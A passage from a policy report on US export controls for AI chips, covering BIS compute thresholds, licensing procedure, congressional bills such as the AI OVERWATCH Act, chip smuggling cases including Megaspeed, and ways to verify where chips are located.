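| 16,000 H100s | Point at which exporters had to send an ally's AIA certificate to BIS | 6 months |
| 50,000 H100s | Diffusion Rule's cap for a whole country | 2 months |
| 75,000 H200s | Ceiling for each approved Chinese buyer in 2026 | 39 days |
| 35,000 GB300s | Licences for G42 and Humain in 2025 | 33 days |
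| 320,000 H100s | Limit for one national validated end user by the end of 2027 | 9 days |
| 200,000 GB300s | Top level of the withdrawn draft of March 2026 | 6 days |

BIS's exception for small buyers was consistent with its frontier test, because a frontier training run on that few chips would take nearly five years, longer than anyone would spend on one run. Its threshold for requiring an ally's certificate also makes sense, since a run at that threshold would take six months, about as long as a developer would plausibly wait. By contrast, the 757 chips that a Chinese company can now rent are far too few for a 10^26-operation training run, so BIS is restricting much smaller projects than those it called frontier training in 2025.

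These times are rough estimates. A developer that trains mostly with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did, could nearly halve them. Very large clusters tend to lose more time to failures and to traffic between chips, so the times in the last two rows are probably too short. The calculation also covers only the final run, but developers use a lot of computing power on experiments beforehand. It also assumes that all the chips work on one job, which a cloud company with hundreds of customers would rarely allow.

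### Why training compute is a weakening guide

A bigger problem is that 10^26 operations can train a more capable model every year. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. In December 2025, Ho and another group put many benchmarks on a single scale and found gains that were somewhat faster but broadly in line with earlier estimates.

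At the eight-month rate, a developer in November 2026 would need only about 1.5 × 10^25 operations to match a model that took 10^26 in January 2025. The 1,700 H100s in the table would finish in a little over eight months instead of nearly five years. This assumes the developer knows the better methods, many of which are trade secrets. Even so, a threshold that BIS set in January 2025 and did not update would have missed models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

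Compute has also become a less reliable way to rank new models by capability. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, although GPT-5 was clearly more capable. OpenAI had gained more from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers, and had not yet scaled that stage up as far as ordinary training. A regulator who ranked the two models by compute would therefore probably have put them in the wrong order. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to use more training compute again for its next generation, so this is only weak evidence that compute has stopped mattering.

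Developers can also gain capability through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The s1 model, released in early 2025, was an open Alibaba model trained further on 1,000 worked solutions produced with Google's Gemini. This training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours. The result beat an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model on competition mathematics by up to 27 per cent. It was much weaker in general and was not a frontier model, but the training had copied a valuable skill with almost no computation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of a much larger effort, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for training. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders cannot easily check its figures.

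The s1 researchers also made their model more accurate by forcing it to reason longer before answering. Developers can therefore improve results by using more inference compute, the computing power used each time a model runs. A threshold on training operations does not count inference compute. BIS had expressly allowed validated end users to sell computing power for inference, and said it would restrict this only if it placed equivalent limits on data centres in the United States.

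Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that open models trailed closed ones by about a year, and in October 2025 that they trailed by about three months. It used different methods for the two estimates, so the gap may have shrunk less than they suggest. If the three-month estimate is right, BIS's exclusion would have released most closed models from control within a few months of their launch.

Compute is still useful as a first filter. It is hard to build a leading model without a great many chips, and the number of chips is one of the few facts officials have before a shipment. The EU's AI Act uses compute this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but lets the developer argue that it does not. This is a better use of a weak proxy than 4E091 was, because someone looks at the model itself before a final decision. The EU can do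 that because it regulates existing models, whereas export officials have to decide about a model that has not been built yet.

### What it means to raise capability

A rule that exempted allies unless a shipment would "raise" frontier AI capability would also need to specify a baseline, a threshold and a date.

Suppose a developer in Lyon owns 10,000 H100s and wants to buy 20,000 GB300s. Its models are about eight months behind the best, and the leading developers use 5 × 10^26 operations per training run. In a 90-day run at 40 per cent utilisation, the Lyon developer could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations on its current chips and 1.6 × 10^26 on the new ones, roughly five times as many.

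That looks like a large increase only if the company has no other way of getting computing power. The table compares the order with three alternatives. The last column shows how much sooner the order would let the company match today's best models, assuming the computation needed keeps halving every eight months.

| Without the order, the company would | Operations in 90 days | The order brings the date forward by |
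|---|---|---|
| Use its present chips | 3 × 10^25 | 19 months |
| Rent 20,000 H100s | 6 × 10^25 | 11 months |
| Rent 20,000 GB300s | 1.6 × 10^26 | Nothing |

An official could defend any of the three rows. The last may be the most realistic if American cloud companies have spare capacity, because they can rent chips in Virginia to a French developer without an export licence. The order would then raise the developer's profits and independence but not its capability. Any buyer that can afford to rent chips could make the same argument, though, and the test would then stop almost nobody. The first row is much easier to apply, since officials can count the chips a company owns, but it treats a purchase as dangerous even when the company could get the same result by renting.

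The company could also download an open model that is only three months behind the frontier, and therefore better than its own. If it did, the chips would not improve what it could use today, but they would help it develop something better.

The threshold matters as much. If "raise" means any improvement on the company's own last model, then every order of new chips counts, including replacements for broken ones. If it means matching today's best models, the Lyon company could do that with the new chips in a little over a year. If it means overtaking the best models at the time, the company would probably fail, because leading developers have been multiplying their training compute by four or five each year and the company's cluster would stay the same size.

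The test therefore needs to specify a date. On the day of delivery, the order gives the company a total of about a third of the compute it needs to match the frontier. Thirteen months later, the company has enough to match the best models from the delivery date, and the chips are likely to stay in service for several years after that. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS would generally have limited licences for these chips to one year instead of the usual four. That would have let BIS reconsider future shipments, but not undo the effect of chips already running.

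### Wording for an allied exemption

BIS has come closest to an explicit frontier-based test in its limits for national validated end users. It set these a generation behind the leading clusters, which Gibson Dunn puts at about 12 months, and published a separate limit for each quarter to the end of 2027. The limits counted a company's total installed computing power instead of what each order added, so they didn't need a baseline. Their weakness is that BIS had to forecast the frontier almost three years ahead.

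The limits did not apply to companies from the 18 partner countries when they built at home. Applying them there would have had the odd effect of making an ally's exemption less valuable as its developers improved. The Lyon company is eight months behind the frontier, within the 12-month margin, so it would need a licence, while a weaker French rival two years behind would not.

Some American officials might accept that, because more frontier developers mean more sets of weights for a foreign intelligence service to steal and more companies under pressure to release models quickly. But American developers could still build the same models without a licence, and the French government would reasonably suspect that the rule was meant to protect those developers from competition.

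Other proposals don't require a judgement about what an ally's chips would add. The data centre moratorium bill sets a test based on foreign laws, not foreign models. A draft international agreement published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, would ban training above 10^24 operations in every participating country. The Lyon company would pass that limit in three days on the chips it already owns, and DeepSeek passed it with V3. Such a ban is far more drastic than any export control, but simpler to word because it has no exemption for allies.

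BIS could adopt a narrower clause that exempts an allied developer if the chips it owns and has on order could not perform more than a stated number of operations in 90 days. BIS could reset the number every quarter. If it set the number at the current frontier of 5 × 10^26, the Lyon company would be exempt, because all its chips together could perform about 1.9 × 10^26 operations. The company would not be exempt if BIS set the number a year behind the frontier, at about 1.1 × 10^26. Officials could check an application with simple arithmetic and would reach the same answer. But the clause would ignore rented chips and clever methods, so it would be a quantity limit that moved with the frontier rather than a full test of capability.

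### Evaluating the developer instead

Officials could avoid proxies by testing the developer's models. Anthropic and OpenAI already test theirs for abilities such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping with biological weapons, and add safeguards when a model reaches certain levels. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own tests of leading models for cyber and biological risk, often before release and with the developers' cooperation. The US Commerce Department, to which BIS belongs, has a similar body called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2025 it reported that three DeepSeek models it had evaluated trailed leading American models. Because DeepSeek had published the weights, the centre did not need the company's consent to test them.

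Capability tests measure what officials care about, which is whether a model can do dangerous things. Tests of cyber attack skills, for example, can identify a dangerous distilled model that took little compute, as well as a model that took a lot of compute but poses little cyber risk. But testers can underestimate a model if they don't find the best prompts or give it the right tools. Written biology tests are also a poor guide to how much practical help a model can give, as the laboratory trial with novices suggests.

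The harder problem for an export decision is that the model can be tested only after the chips have been exported. If the Lyon company applies in January, it might receive the chips in April, have the cluster running in July, finish a 90-day training run in October and submit the model for testing in November. The official who approved the sale in January would not learn what it had enabled until November, when the company would already have the chips and the model.

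In January, an official can examine only the company's previous model. Doing so would show how far behind the company is, which helps in choosing a threshold, and whether it tests its models and acts on the results. A company that found a dangerous ability last year and delayed release until it had fixed the problem is a lower risk than one that did not test for such abilities. European developers of models above the AI Act's threshold must already evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so some of this evidence should exist without new American requirements. But it describes the company's conduct with a weaker model, and a fivefold increase in compute could produce abilities that the last evaluation did not reveal.

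Security is easier to judge in advance than capability. An assessor can visit the data centre before the chips arrive, check who has access and how fast data can leave, and return every year, as BIS planned for the storage of weights abroad. If BIS mainly worries that China will steal or rent what an ally builds with the chips, a security test also addresses that worry more directly than a capability test. It would not penalise the Lyon company for developing more capable AI, but it would do nothing about a model that the company chose to publish.

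BIS could use later evaluations if it had large orders delivered in stages. The Lyon company might receive 10,000 GB300s first and the other 10,000 after independent testers had examined the model trained on the first batch, so that their findings could affect the decision. This would delay the company by most of a year when it is eight months behind the leaders, and its American competitors would not have to wait.

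## Who applies the test, and under what authority

BIS could require staged delivery to the Lyon company only as a licence condition, and sales to France don't need a licence. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any licence application, and can appeal against the outcome as far as the President.

### From application to decision

The Polish developer's order of 1,000 B200s for Malaysia has needed a licence since November 2026. The seller applies online, naming the parties, the chips and the intended use. ECRA directs the President to handle applications under Executive Order 12981, signed by President Clinton in 1995, which sets the deadlines. Congress added only a non-binding statement that officials should decide within about 30 days.

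| Stage | Who decides | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | BIS sends the application to the other departments, or decides it alone | 9 |
| Recommendations | State, Defense and Energy each recommend approval or denial; silence counts as no objection | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The chair, a Commerce official, after hearing the others | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 69 |
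| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority vote | 85 |
| President | The President | Case must arrive by day 90 |

The wait can be much longer than the official time limit, because the clock stops while BIS waits for more information from the applicant, sends an officer to visit the buyer, or seeks assurances from the buyer's government. BIS might well do all three for an application involving a data centre in Malaysia.

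Commerce has the most power at the Operating Committee, where its own official decides. If the Defense Department still objects to the Malaysian sale, one of its Senate-confirmed officials has to appeal in writing within five days, which few officials would do over a routine order. At the two higher levels, Commerce has one of four votes.

A presumption determines whether the reviewer or the seller has to give reasons. If the same chips were going to Kuwait, where BIS presumes approval, a reviewer who wanted to refuse would have to identify a problem with the buyer or the deal. If the buyer had a parent company in Shenzhen, the seller would have to explain why the sale deserved an exception. In the Malaysian case, a reviewer can hold up the order just by saying that the file doesn't resolve the risk of diversion. Officials apply these presumptions to themselves, so the presumptions have force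 only to the extent that officials habitually follow them.

ECRA contains one substantive test for every application. Officials must assess how the export would affect the US defence industrial base and refuse it if the harm would be significant. This test protects American military supplies but does not cover what the buyer could build.

A seller that BIS intends to refuse has 20 days to answer, and can later appeal to the under secretary who heads BIS. It can do little after that, because ECRA exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually ask a federal court to overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary or unreasonably late. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company on the Entity List, argued that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers, but in 2022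 it failed to persuade the federal appeals court in Washington to suspend its listing. The same exemption let BIS issue the November 2026 rule without asking for comments first.

### What BIS can handle

BIS received 37,943 licence applications in fiscal year 2023, processed them in 38 days on average and refused 2 per cent, according to figures Reuters cited in August 2025. By then thousands of applications were waiting, and an American official told Reuters the backlog was the longest in more than 30 years.

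BIS opened the route for H200 sales to China on 15 January 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that by 11 May, 116 days later, BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Those included 150,000 for Tencent, twice the ceiling per buyer that news reports gave in May. A shortage of staff therefore can't fully explain the backlog, since BIS can move quickly on sales that the administration cares about.

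BIS is still a small agency, with fewer than 600 employees in 2024 to license and police American exports of dual-use goods worldwide. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal year 2025 and raised that to $235 million for 2026. About a dozen export control officers work abroad, and a single officer in Singapore has covered most of South-East Asia, which includes four of the five newly restricted countries.

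The November 2026 rule gives these officials many more applications to review, including those that existing data centres submit before the February deadline. The officials have no published factors for judging the data centre applications.

Investigators face the same pressure. According to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarise, Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and Commerce passed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026.

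### Is renting out computing power an export?

BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside the EAR because, in words WilmerHale quotes, the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A Chinese developer that rented H100s in Norway received only the results of its calculations.

BIS then backed the Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 but has not passed the Senate. The bill would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled equipment whose use could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). This power could cover renting chips remotely, wherever they are. In November BIS imposed its data centre control without waiting for the bill.

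The case for BIS's authority is that ECRA counts a new end use or end user as a transfer, and that the weapons controls in Part 744 have long forbidden particular uses. On this reading, the November rule regulates servers, as the EAR always have, and only adds another forbidden use. BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

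The argument against BIS having this authority under current law is that very little changes when a Norwegian operator replaces a French customer with a Chinese one. The same company still runs the same servers in the same building to sell computing time. If the customer is the "end user", then every cloud customer always was, and BIS's earlier advice was wrong. If the operator is the end user, BIS has to show that selling the same service to someone else is a new end use. WilmerHale adds that BIS's support for the bill suggests that BIS itself thought it needed a new statute.

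That last point is fairly weak, because agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they have, and American courts usually give little weight to bills that did not pass. The old advice is a better argument because companies built businesses on it, although an agency may change its interpretation if it explains why. BIS's position seems strongest when an exporter knows at the time of sale that the data centre will serve restricted companies, since that works like the older end-use controls. It is weakest against an operator that bought its chips in 2024 and has since changed only its customers. A court could uphold the rule in the first case and reject it in the second.

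Getting the question before a court is difficult. The operator cannot bring an ordinary challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act. It could serve the Chinese customer without a licence, wait for BIS to penalise it, and then dispute BIS's authority. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, federal judges have interpreted statutes without deferring to the agency, so the operator might win. But BIS could meanwhile put it on the Entity List and cut off its supply of chips. Few companies would take that risk, so most will probably comply even if the rule is invalid.

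BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the President's National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue it. The wording probably makes no legal difference, because BIS issued the rule under its own powers and the President may direct it to do so. But it may matter in practice, because the Treasury has no seat on the committees that settle licence disputes, so Commerce officials who may not have wanted the rule will decide most data centre applications case by case. A Norwegian minister who asks what those officials will accept may get different answers from the Treasury and BIS.

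### Bills that would set the tests in law

Members of Congress from both parties have tried to take some of these decisions away from BIS. Their bills mostly concern sales to China, but some also include relief for trusted companies.

| Bill | Progress by early December 2026 | Relief for allies or trusted companies | Test that officials would apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Passed the Senate in 2025 as part of the defence bill; later removed | Trusted American companies | The chip's performance, and whether American buyers are waiting |
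| SAFE CHIPS Act | Introduced in December 2025 | None; it concerns only adversary countries | Whether the chip is better than those already allowed |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, House version | Committee approval, 42 to 2, in January 2026 | Trusted American companies; allies perhaps later | Several certifications to Congress, which can block a licence |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, Senate version | Added to the Senate's 2027 defence bill in July 2026 | The same | Similar certifications, with notice but no power to block |

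The GAIN AI Act would have given American customers priority for AI chips. The text in the Congressional Record (2025) calls for restricting exports of less advanced AI chips to countries of concern while American buyers "are waiting and unable to acquire those same chips". Officials could check this condition against order books without assessing military risk. The Senate passed the Act in October 2025 as part of a defence bill that passed by 77 votes to 20 (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). Congress later removed it from the bill after the White House and Nvidia opposed it. Its author, Senator Jim Banks, says that BIS adopted its core principles in the January 2026 rule for China. That rule requires exporters to certify that their sales won't delay American orders.

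The SAFE CHIPS Act is simpler because it would leave officials no judgement to make. For 30 months, BIS would have to deny China and other adversaries any chip better than those it allowed them when the bill was introduced. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) presents the bill as an extension of the existing restrictions. If Congress had passed it promptly, it would have prevented the January 2026 rule.

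### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The House version, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would require a licence for every advanced chip sold to China, Russia and four other countries, or to companies from those countries anywhere else. At least 30 days before approving a licence, BIS would have to send the application to two congressional committees and certify, among other things, that it has verifiable means of ensuring that the buyer does not support its country's military, intelligence or surveillance services, even indirectly. China's intelligence law makes that hard to certify for Chinese buyers.

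Another certification comes close to a frontier capability test, although it measures hardware. Officials must find that the sale "will not adversely impact" the American advantage over the buyer's country in total installed computing power. If they read this literally, they could never certify a sale to China, because every chip China imports narrows the advantage. A practical official would ask whether the harm was large enough to matter. The 880,000 chips that BIS approved by May would have about 14 billion TPP if they were all H200s, roughly 18 times what the Diffusion Rule allowed ordinary buyers in one country over three years. The bill sets no threshold for how much is too much.

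Congress could then block the licence by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. The bill borrows this procedure from the review of major arms sales, where Congress has never stopped a sale with such a resolution. The President can veto a resolution, and probably would after just approving the sale. Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. In June, Representative Brian Mast, who wrote the bill, offered a text for the defence bill. That text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), keeps the procedure but leaves out the fast-track rules for voting on a resolution. It would also require an annual Defense Department report on how the Chinese army uses AI, the kind of assessment GAO found missing in the 1990s.

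The Senate version, the U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), would give Congress notice but no power to block. Instead, BIS would have to refuse every chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, which rules out the B200 but not the H200. BIS would also have to refuse any data centre chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 if its TPP is 4,800 or more. A new data centre chip with half the H200's computing power would therefore be forbidden, while the H200 could still be exported. This is presumably meant to stop companies from designing special versions for China, as Nvidia did in 2022. Both versions also cover chips with fast memory, whatever their computing power, so they would control the H20.

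The exemption for a "trusted United States person" matters more to allied countries. Such a company could install chips without a licence anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, as long as it or a subsidiary kept ownership and control of them. To qualify it would have to:

- meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and remote access
- keep at least half of its advanced computing power in the United States
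- have no more than 10 per cent of its ultimate ownership in countries of concern
- check its customers thoroughly
- prefer chips from factories that support American manufacturing
- pass an annual audit or submit a yearly attestation

These conditions resemble those for the Diffusion Rule's universal validated end users, which were also open to companies from the 18 listed partners. Most of them suit the risk of diversion, but the preference for American-made chips is industrial policy. A small American cloud company with trusted status could build in the UAE without the licence it now needs. However, the exemption lifts only the older requirements in §§ 742.6 and 744.23, not the new one in § 744.24, so the company would still need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

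Only one sentence covers allied companies. Under it, BIS "shall consider options" for extending the exemption to certain allied countries, so BIS could comply by considering them and taking no further action. The Senate version defines an allied country as any in Country Group A on 1 January 2026. This definition includes Singapore, which BIS has since listed as a diversion risk, and excludes the UAE, which BIS moved into the group in July.

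### The 2027 defence bill

Banks announced on 14 July that the Senate's defence bill would include his version of the AI OVERWATCH Act. His office's summary, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), describes a milder bill than the one he had introduced, with an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips and certifications close to those in the January rule. The same day, the Senate failed to open debate, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against. On 22 July the House passed its own defence bill by 219 votes to 206, without comparable chip provisions (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). In September Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to press Congress to drop or soften the measures, according to a Politico story reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*.

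On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leader to approve adding three measures to the final defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* lists them as the AI OVERWATCH Act; the Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking chips; and the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools. They are very likely to become law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. But negotiators had not yet released the text, and accounts of it differ. Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months on chips like the B200, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent one.

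According to both accounts, the final measure would restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad. If so, Congress would settle much of the dispute over BIS's authority, and allied data centres would face a control that BIS alone could not lift. Neither account indicates whether the exemption for trusted companies survived.

### Speed, predictability and trade bargaining

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can tighten or loosen export controls faster than Congress can. On 29 September 2025 it extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, a change known as the Affiliates Rule. This brought Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker whose Chinese owner was on the list, under American restrictions. BIS suspended the rule 42 days later, as the Trump administration had promised in its trade deal with China (International Trade Insights, 2025). The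 suspension was to last until 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

A rule that BIS presents as a security measure can become a concession in talks to which an ally is not a party. Friendly governments can bargain too, as the UAE did with its investments. Individual licensing decisions have also involved payments to the US government. In August 2025, before the 25 per cent charge on H200 sales, President Trump said the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue from certain licensed chip sales to China. Broad agency discretion favours buyers that have something to offer and leaves others exposed to deals they cannot influence.

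Fixed rules in statute would remove most of that exposure because a President could not trade them away, but they are hard to correct. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, recalls that Congress moved commercial satellites to the munitions list in 1998 after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and Congress did not let the President move satellites back until 2013. The former congressman voted for the 1998 measure and now cites it as a warning against all three chip bills. The example shows how slowly Congress can correct a statute, but it is weaker evidence that allied buyers would turn away from American chips. The satellite law made even close allies apply for licences, while these bills mostly restrict China. A French company whose own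 purchases were unaffected would have less reason to avoid American chips.

Under the MATCH Act, American officials would first negotiate with key allies over chipmaking tools, and the administration would then have to impose controls on foreign companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. Allied governments would know during the negotiations that Congress had already ordered these controls, which would give American officials leverage but little room to compromise.

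A congressional veto would be the slowest method and would add little certainty. Each licence would wait at least 30 days, or 60 under the Senate's notice rule if BIS submitted it in the summer, and a buyer could not tell whether members would object. The notice might have more effect than the veto, because senior committee members could delay deals informally by raising objections before any vote, as they have often done with arms sales. That would make it harder for a President to promise licences in trade talks. The procedure would not affect ordinary allied buyers, because it covers only companies from countries of concern.

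None of these bills, as introduced, would stop BIS from extending its licence requirement to Germany, which the Secretary can do after consulting one other official. If BIS did that after the AI OVERWATCH Act passed with its exemption intact, a German cloud company would need a licence to expand its own data centre in Frankfurt, while a trusted American competitor could expand there without one.

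## Verifying where chips are and what they are used for

Whether Congress or BIS writes the conditions for an exemption, officials still have to check that buyers meet them. For a data centre in an allied country, they need to know whether the chips arrived and stayed there, who owns the company that bought them, who uses them remotely, and what they compute. An inspector with a list of serial numbers can confirm delivery in a day, but nobody has yet shown a reliable way to tell what a large cluster is computing if its operator wants to hide it.

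### Confirming delivery

AI servers and the chips inside them carry serial numbers, and the manufacturer records which customer received them. BIS officers can use these records in end-use checks. The officers may visit a buyer before BIS decides on a licence, to check whether it is a real business, or after delivery, to check whether the goods are there.

An officer can check a site by inspecting a random sample of its chips. If a tenth of the 10,000 chips a site should have are gone, and the officer picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, at least one will be missing about 96 per cent of the time. If only one chip in a hundred is gone, the officer needs a sample of about 300 for a similar chance of detection. Sampling matters to an agency with about a dozen officers abroad, but it works only if the officer chooses the sample and the operator has no time to borrow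 machines from elsewhere.

Serial number labels alone are weak evidence. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers to China. They alleged that the group had put non-working replicas in a warehouse, with labels from the real machines, to satisfy auditors. Recent Nvidia data centre chips allow a better check because each holds its own cryptographic key. An inspector could send a chip a random number and have the chip sign it with the key, which a replica could not do.

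Under a policy from October 2022, if a host government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS begins adding the buyer to its Unverified List, which takes away licence exceptions. After another 60 days, it can start moving the buyer to the Entity List. This gives the buyer a reason to lobby its government to allow the check.

### How many chips reach China illegally

A visit shows where the chips are on one day. Estimates of how many move afterwards vary widely, because smugglers don't publish sales figures.

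Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied heavily on press reports of individual deals and had to guess how many went unreported. Epoch AI later estimated that the total smuggled by the end of 2025 was about 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

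In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. If buyers paid about $60,000 per B200, server included, that comes to roughly 16,000 chips, or 37,000 H100 equivalents. A full year at that rate would be about 150,000 H100 equivalents, which is near the middle of the other estimates. All of these estimates rest on partial evidence and may draw on some of the same press reports.

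Prosecutors have brought several large cases:

| Date of charges | Place | Goods | How the sellers allegedly hid the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Singapore | Servers worth about $390 million | Three men lied to suppliers about who would end up with them. |
| August 2025 | California | H100s and other Nvidia chips | Two people shipped them through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. |
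| November 2025 | Florida | 400 A100s, with later orders that agents stopped | Four people used a front company and sent the goods through Malaysia and Thailand. |
| December 2025 | Texas | At least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s | A network used false buyers and put another brand's labels on the chips. A Houston company and its owner had already pleaded guilty. |
| March 2026 | New York | Servers worth $2.5 billion, of which at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks | A South-East Asian company posed as the user. |

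More recently, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* (Tom's Hardware) reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, which would hold more than 7,000 chips at the usual eight per server.

The amounts in the table that prosecutors tied to diversion total a little over $1 billion, or perhaps 25,000 chips, a small fraction of even the middle estimates. It seems more likely that prosecutors have reached only a small part of the trade than that the estimates are too high. A case needs a cooperative witness, a seizure or a carelessly written document, and most illegal sales probably leave none of these within an American court's reach.

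### Megaspeed

BIS put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, on the Entity List in November 2026. The investigation of the company involves at least four governments, each of which can see only part of the chips' route.

Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's local company at the FBI's request. The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026), citing an unnamed senior Indonesian official, reports that they found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, and no AI processors. The official alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it had then gone to China, possibly by private jet. The empty racks are consistent with that account, but also with the chips never having reached Indonesia.

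Singapore's authorities are examining whether servers exported through the city to Malaysia went somewhere other than their declared destination. Malaysia's trade ministry is checking customs records for chips belonging to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate. Officials had already visited data centres that Speedmatrix used, but according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, the ministry said that such routine visits "should not be taken to mean that a company has been cleared". A visit cannot clear a company if the officials do not know how many chips they should expect to find.

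Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and told reporters in December 2025 that there was no evidence it had exported chips to China. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to make a "comprehensive census" of its processors. The census could resolve much of the dispute if BIS gets the serial numbers and its officers can test a random sample. If the census produces only a total, outsiders will have to trust a count that Megaspeed paid for.

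The Gigabyte server in the Chinese company's loan documents, a GB300 rack with 72 chips, is firmer evidence of diversion. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte traced its serial numbers to a sample unit for a Malaysian customer, with which it had signed an agreement against resale to restricted destinations. The documents linked the rack to a Shanghai site associated with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. The serial numbers were good evidence once somebody had found the rack, but until then they had not revealed that it had left Malaysia.

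### Malaysia's records

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a permit and give the ministry 30 days' notice to export, reexport or transship American AI chips. It has not required a permit to import them. The government therefore had a record of chips that left legally but none of chips that arrived, so officials could not detect a smuggled rack by comparing the two. The Rakyat Post reports that the government admits it lacks specific laws against physical reexports, which seems to conflict with the permit rule. By the ministry's account, whoever sent the Gigabyte rack onwards without a permit broke Malaysian law.

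Public trade figures are a poor substitute for such records. They show that Malaysia imports a lot of AI hardware, but customs categories generally combine AI servers with ordinary computers, and the value of imports is a poor guide to how many chips stayed in the country. Sales figures can also mislead. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia billed 18 per cent of its revenue to customers in Singapore, but goods shipped there accounted for less than 2 per cent.

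In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials could check one figure against the other. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, a site that declares 10,000 GB300s should draw about 20 megawatts. If it draws 8, more than half of the chips are idle or somewhere else, and officials have a reason to inspect the site. But the comparison would not reveal a theft of 500 chips, because normal changes in workload affect power use by more than the 1 megawatt or so that those chips draw.

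The new reporting duty needs to cover data centre tenants as well as landlords. Speedmatrix rents space in other companies' data centres and brings in its own servers, so a landlord could truthfully report that it had imported nothing. Reporting serial numbers would help more than reporting totals, because BIS could match them with the monthly reports it now receives for American-owned sites.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

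Governments could also find out where a chip is without visiting it. A trusted computer, known as a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark times the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

distance ≤ 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a chip's reply to a server takes 4 milliseconds round trip, the chip is within 600 kilometres of that server. It is usually much closer, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre and network equipment adds delay. An operator can delay a reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot speed it up. The operator therefore cannot make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Singapore just by rerouting its traffic.

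A reply shows that a chip is outside mainland China only if it arrives sooner than light could travel to the nearest Chinese territory and back. The distances below are approximate and ignore disputed islands.

| Landmark | Nearest part of mainland China or Hainan | Answer must arrive within |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | 5,100 km | 34 milliseconds |
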